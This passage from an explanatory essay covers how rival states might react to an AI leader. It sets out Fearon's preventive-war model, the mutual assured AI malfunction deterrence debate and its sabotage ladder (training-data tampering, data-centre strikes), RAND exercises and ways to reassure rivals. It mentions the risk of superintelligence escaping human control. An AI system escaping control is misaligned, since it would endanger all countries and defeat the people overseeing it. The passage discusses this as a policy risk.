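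The President and his officials can move much faster. Trump banned Anthropic a day after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and Commerce restricted Anthropic's new models three days after their release. A company would have to hide its intentions from these officials until it no longer needed them, which would take a long time if its plan required factories, test ranges or soldiers. Cyber operations are easier to hide, but victims would start looking for the attacker.

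A company with the President's support is in a better position because officials can classify the work, fund it from existing budgets and grant the permits, all lawfully and without a public debate. Opponents would then depend on leaks, lawsuits and Congress's control of future funding, none of which is likely to stop an operation planned for the next few weeks.

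## What would rival states do in the meantime?

Foreign governments can respond without waiting for a leak, a lawsuit or an election. A rival that expects the leader to dominate it has a reason to act while it still can, and the time the leader needs to build, test and deploy its weapons gives it a chance to do so. The rival may not care that a private company holds the AI. After Google's DeepMind built a superhuman Go-playing program, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

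### Why a country might fight before it weakens

War destroys so much that two governments should usually be able to find a deal they both prefer. One reason they may fail, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that a country that is getting stronger can't commit to keeping a deal once it no longer has to.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 points to the rival, and it would lose 20 points by fighting a war, whatever the outcome. Today it has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 30 points to it (0.5 × 100 − 20). Once the leader has deployed its new weapons, the rival's chance falls to 20 per cent and war is worth nothing (0.2 × 100 − 20). The leader can then demand everything, and the rival gains nothing by refusing. The rival therefore has to choose between war now, worth 30 points, and surrender later, worth none. It would prefer a permanent even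 split, worth 50, but it has no reason to believe the leader would keep to one once it had the weapons.

The leader could offer the rival everything it wants until the weapons are ready. Fearon's model allows for this, and war now is still the better choice if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning now and later, δ (delta) is how much the rival values each period compared with the one before, and c is the rival's cost of war as a multiple of what the stakes are worth in the first period. If δ is 0.9, all periods together are worth ten times the first, so one period is worth 10 points and c is 2. The left side is then 0.22 and the right side 0.02, so the rival should fight. Even a generous offer is worth only 10 points if it lasts one period.

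In this model, the rival reasonably fears the peace terms it will have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an invasion and both countries agree about who would win a war. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk a war, but didn't cause the war by itself.

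Nuclear weapons make sabotage a more plausible response than all-out war. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rival values surrender at 0, preserving the present balance at 50 and nuclear war at −1,000. It should surrender rather than start a nuclear war. But suppose a cyberattack on the leader's data centres has a 50 per cent chance of preserving the balance and a 1 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. The attack is then worth 15 points (0.5 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000), which is better than surrender.

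### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to reason like this. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they describe a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to disable its project first. If the threat is convincing, nobody tries. The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
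2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by tampering with training data.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or drones hit the data centres.
5. The rival threatens or attacks other targets.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Both sides also need to know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose fully autonomous AI research as one such threshold. A superhuman AI researcher would let its owner cross that threshold, so the owner could face an attack before the AI had designed any weapons.

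They think AI projects are currently easy targets. The data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and hot, most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Sabotage has precedents. The Allies attacked Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States used cyberattacks against Iran's and North Korea's. But none of these countries could have retaliated with a nuclear strike on the American mainland, as China could.

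### Would the threat work?

That difference is behind the most serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will change once officials understand the stakes, just as nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may change, but the United States could still retaliate.

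Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that there is a clear threshold, because AI improves gradually. China would have to decide what share of research tasks OpenAI's agents would have to complete unaided to trigger an attack, and then detect when they reached it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. The United States hasn't specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has shut down its power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could automate its last few research tasks without outsiders knowing.

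AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* develops this last point, arguing that poor visibility undermines MAIM as a whole. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but MAIM's threat still can't work if nobody knows when to carry it out.

MAIM also depends on how fast AI improves. David Abecassis writes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that an intelligence explosion could take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months or years. MAIM therefore works best when progress is fast enough for the leader to gain a lead that frightens its rivals, but slow enough for them to respond.

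Other critics ask why a country would give in to threats of sabotage, since the worst a saboteur can do is make it lose the project, which it would also lose by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that MAIM becomes unstable if missile strikes are the only kind of sabotage left, so protection that blocks the other kinds could make matters worse.

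The critics show that a rival couldn't count on sabotage to work, and that the threat of it might not stop a leader, but they don't rule out a frightened rival trying it anyway.

### Would governments be frightened enough?

The risk of an attack depends heavily on what officials believe about AI. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that could make a country attack, and Patell and Guest place their estimate of the risk at the low end of the debate. Clark (2025) concludes from this research in *Import AI 430* that explaining powerful AI to policymakers could make war more likely, because they would take it more seriously.

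Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they expect a rival to be much more willing to take such risks if it could see that an intelligence explosion was under way.

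The doubters have some historical support. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, but decided against it, and China tested one in 1964. Since they held back even though nuclear weapons were well understood, officials might well hesitate to attack a hostile country over a weapon that nobody had seen.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is more pessimistic. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons and the option of striking first makes the rivalry less stable. The model shows how sabotage could be rational, but this result depends on the payoffs assigned to each choice, which nobody has measured.

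### What officials did in RAND's exercises

RAND has also asked people to make these decisions in its Day After AGI exercises, where players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence first reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for help.

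The players spent much of their time trying to judge whether either claim was true. Many wanted to speed up American companies with investment, looser energy rules or access to secret government data. Players most worried about falling behind China recommended accelerating American progress or countering China's, while those most worried about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

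This suggests that officials' beliefs about AI would shape their response more than the facts of the crisis, since all the players had the same facts. Rich Girven of RAND writes that even experienced policymakers struggled with the uncertainty. Ten runs of a later scenario in the series, about an AI-designed virus, involved 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts, according to Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026).

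But everyone in Two Moonshots played an American official, so nobody had to decide, as a Chinese leader, whether to attack the company's data centres. Players also don't have to live with the results of their advice. In another exercise, Intelligence Rising, teams do play rival governments and companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and found that AI races were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding disaster. These are the impressions of people who designed or ran the game, so they are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for forecasting.

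### Slower ways to resist

A rival could also steal the leader's model. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is also much less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

A rival could put its existing nuclear weapons on higher alert within days, but building more would take years. It could also form a coalition against the leader, pooling chips, researchers and intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the leader's allies to worry about superintelligence, because they would suffer too if it escaped human control. But coalitions take time to organise, and each member might prefer a separate deal with the leader.

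Supply-chain pressure can be quicker. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need, and suspended them within weeks after a deal with the United States. But a leader whose supplies were cut off could keep using the chips it already had, so the cutoff would do little against a project expected to finish in months. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

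A rival might simply prepare to survive the leader's new weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar strategy for the United States, which would become more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons without trying to win the race or stop it. China could do the same by disconnecting critical systems and hiding its missiles better, and neither measure would give the United States a good excuse to attack.

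Rival states could also negotiate. Kreps and colleagues describe a proposal, in a volume on the AGI race, for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. This would be hard to enforce because the same model can write software for a bank or a missile.

### Could the leader reassure its rivals?

Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles. The consequences that deter the United States from breaking a promise today may no longer deter it once it is vastly more powerful. And even if the present government is sincere, it may change its mind, or its successor may not be sincere.

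Public promises are therefore weak by themselves. Patell and Guest also discuss training AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, using its hardware to limit what it can do, and changing the procedures for using it or going to war. They have more hope for steps they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten a rival's survival. The most ambitious of these rely on technology that doesn't exist yet.

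Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure how much danger it is in. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain one if it is, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The rival's overall chance of losing its independence this way is 12.5 per cent. If reassurance cuts the third probability to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 5 per cent, which might be low enough for the rival to see war as the worse option. A rival that expected to catch up eventually would need reassurance only until it did.

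A promise of good intentions would not prevent accidents, though. China could trust the American president completely and still want to stop an American project that might escape everyone's control. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence risks losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They write that China doesn't yet appear determined to race, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so.

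### Power and limited wars

Even a leader that deployed its weapons without interference might not get its way. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States had far better weapons than the Taliban. After 20 years and about $2.3 trillion, the United States withdrew in 2021, and the Taliban returned to power. It could probably have won by using everything it had and accepting any number of civilian deaths, but it never cared enough about Afghanistan to do that. In most wars, each side uses only part of its strength, so the side that cares more can often outlast the one with better technology.

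AI could weaken this argument. If robots did the fighting and the occupying, fewer soldiers would die and voters would have less reason to demand a withdrawal. The argument also offers no reassurance to a country whose enemy is determined to destroy it. It is strongest against the idea that a technological lead would let one government control many unwilling populations for decades with losses it was willing to accept.

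If rivals found the argument convincing, they would have less reason to attack early, because a country has much less to fear from losing a trade dispute than from losing its government.

### Secrecy, speed or an offer

A leader could try to hide its lead, since satellite images can show a data centre but not how good the AI inside it is. If the leader kept spies out and worked only on software, its rivals might not react. But secrecy would make it almost impossible to reassure them, and a rival that discovered part of the project might assume the worst about the rest.

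Speed would help the leader if it could finish before its rivals noticed the danger, agreed on a response and carried it out. But the rivals could prepare sabotage years ahead, since their intelligence agencies already break into foreign computer networks. A plan that needed robot factories would give them plenty of time. Rivals that expected the leader to move very fast would also have to attack earlier, on weaker evidence.

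The leader's safest course would be to offer rivals something that reduced its future power over them. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours gain some too, to give them less reason to attack. An AI leader could similarly share chips or models, or help its rivals protect their nuclear weapons. Such concessions would be more credible than a promise because they would change what the leader could do, but the leader would also give up at least part of the dominance its lead was supposed to bring.
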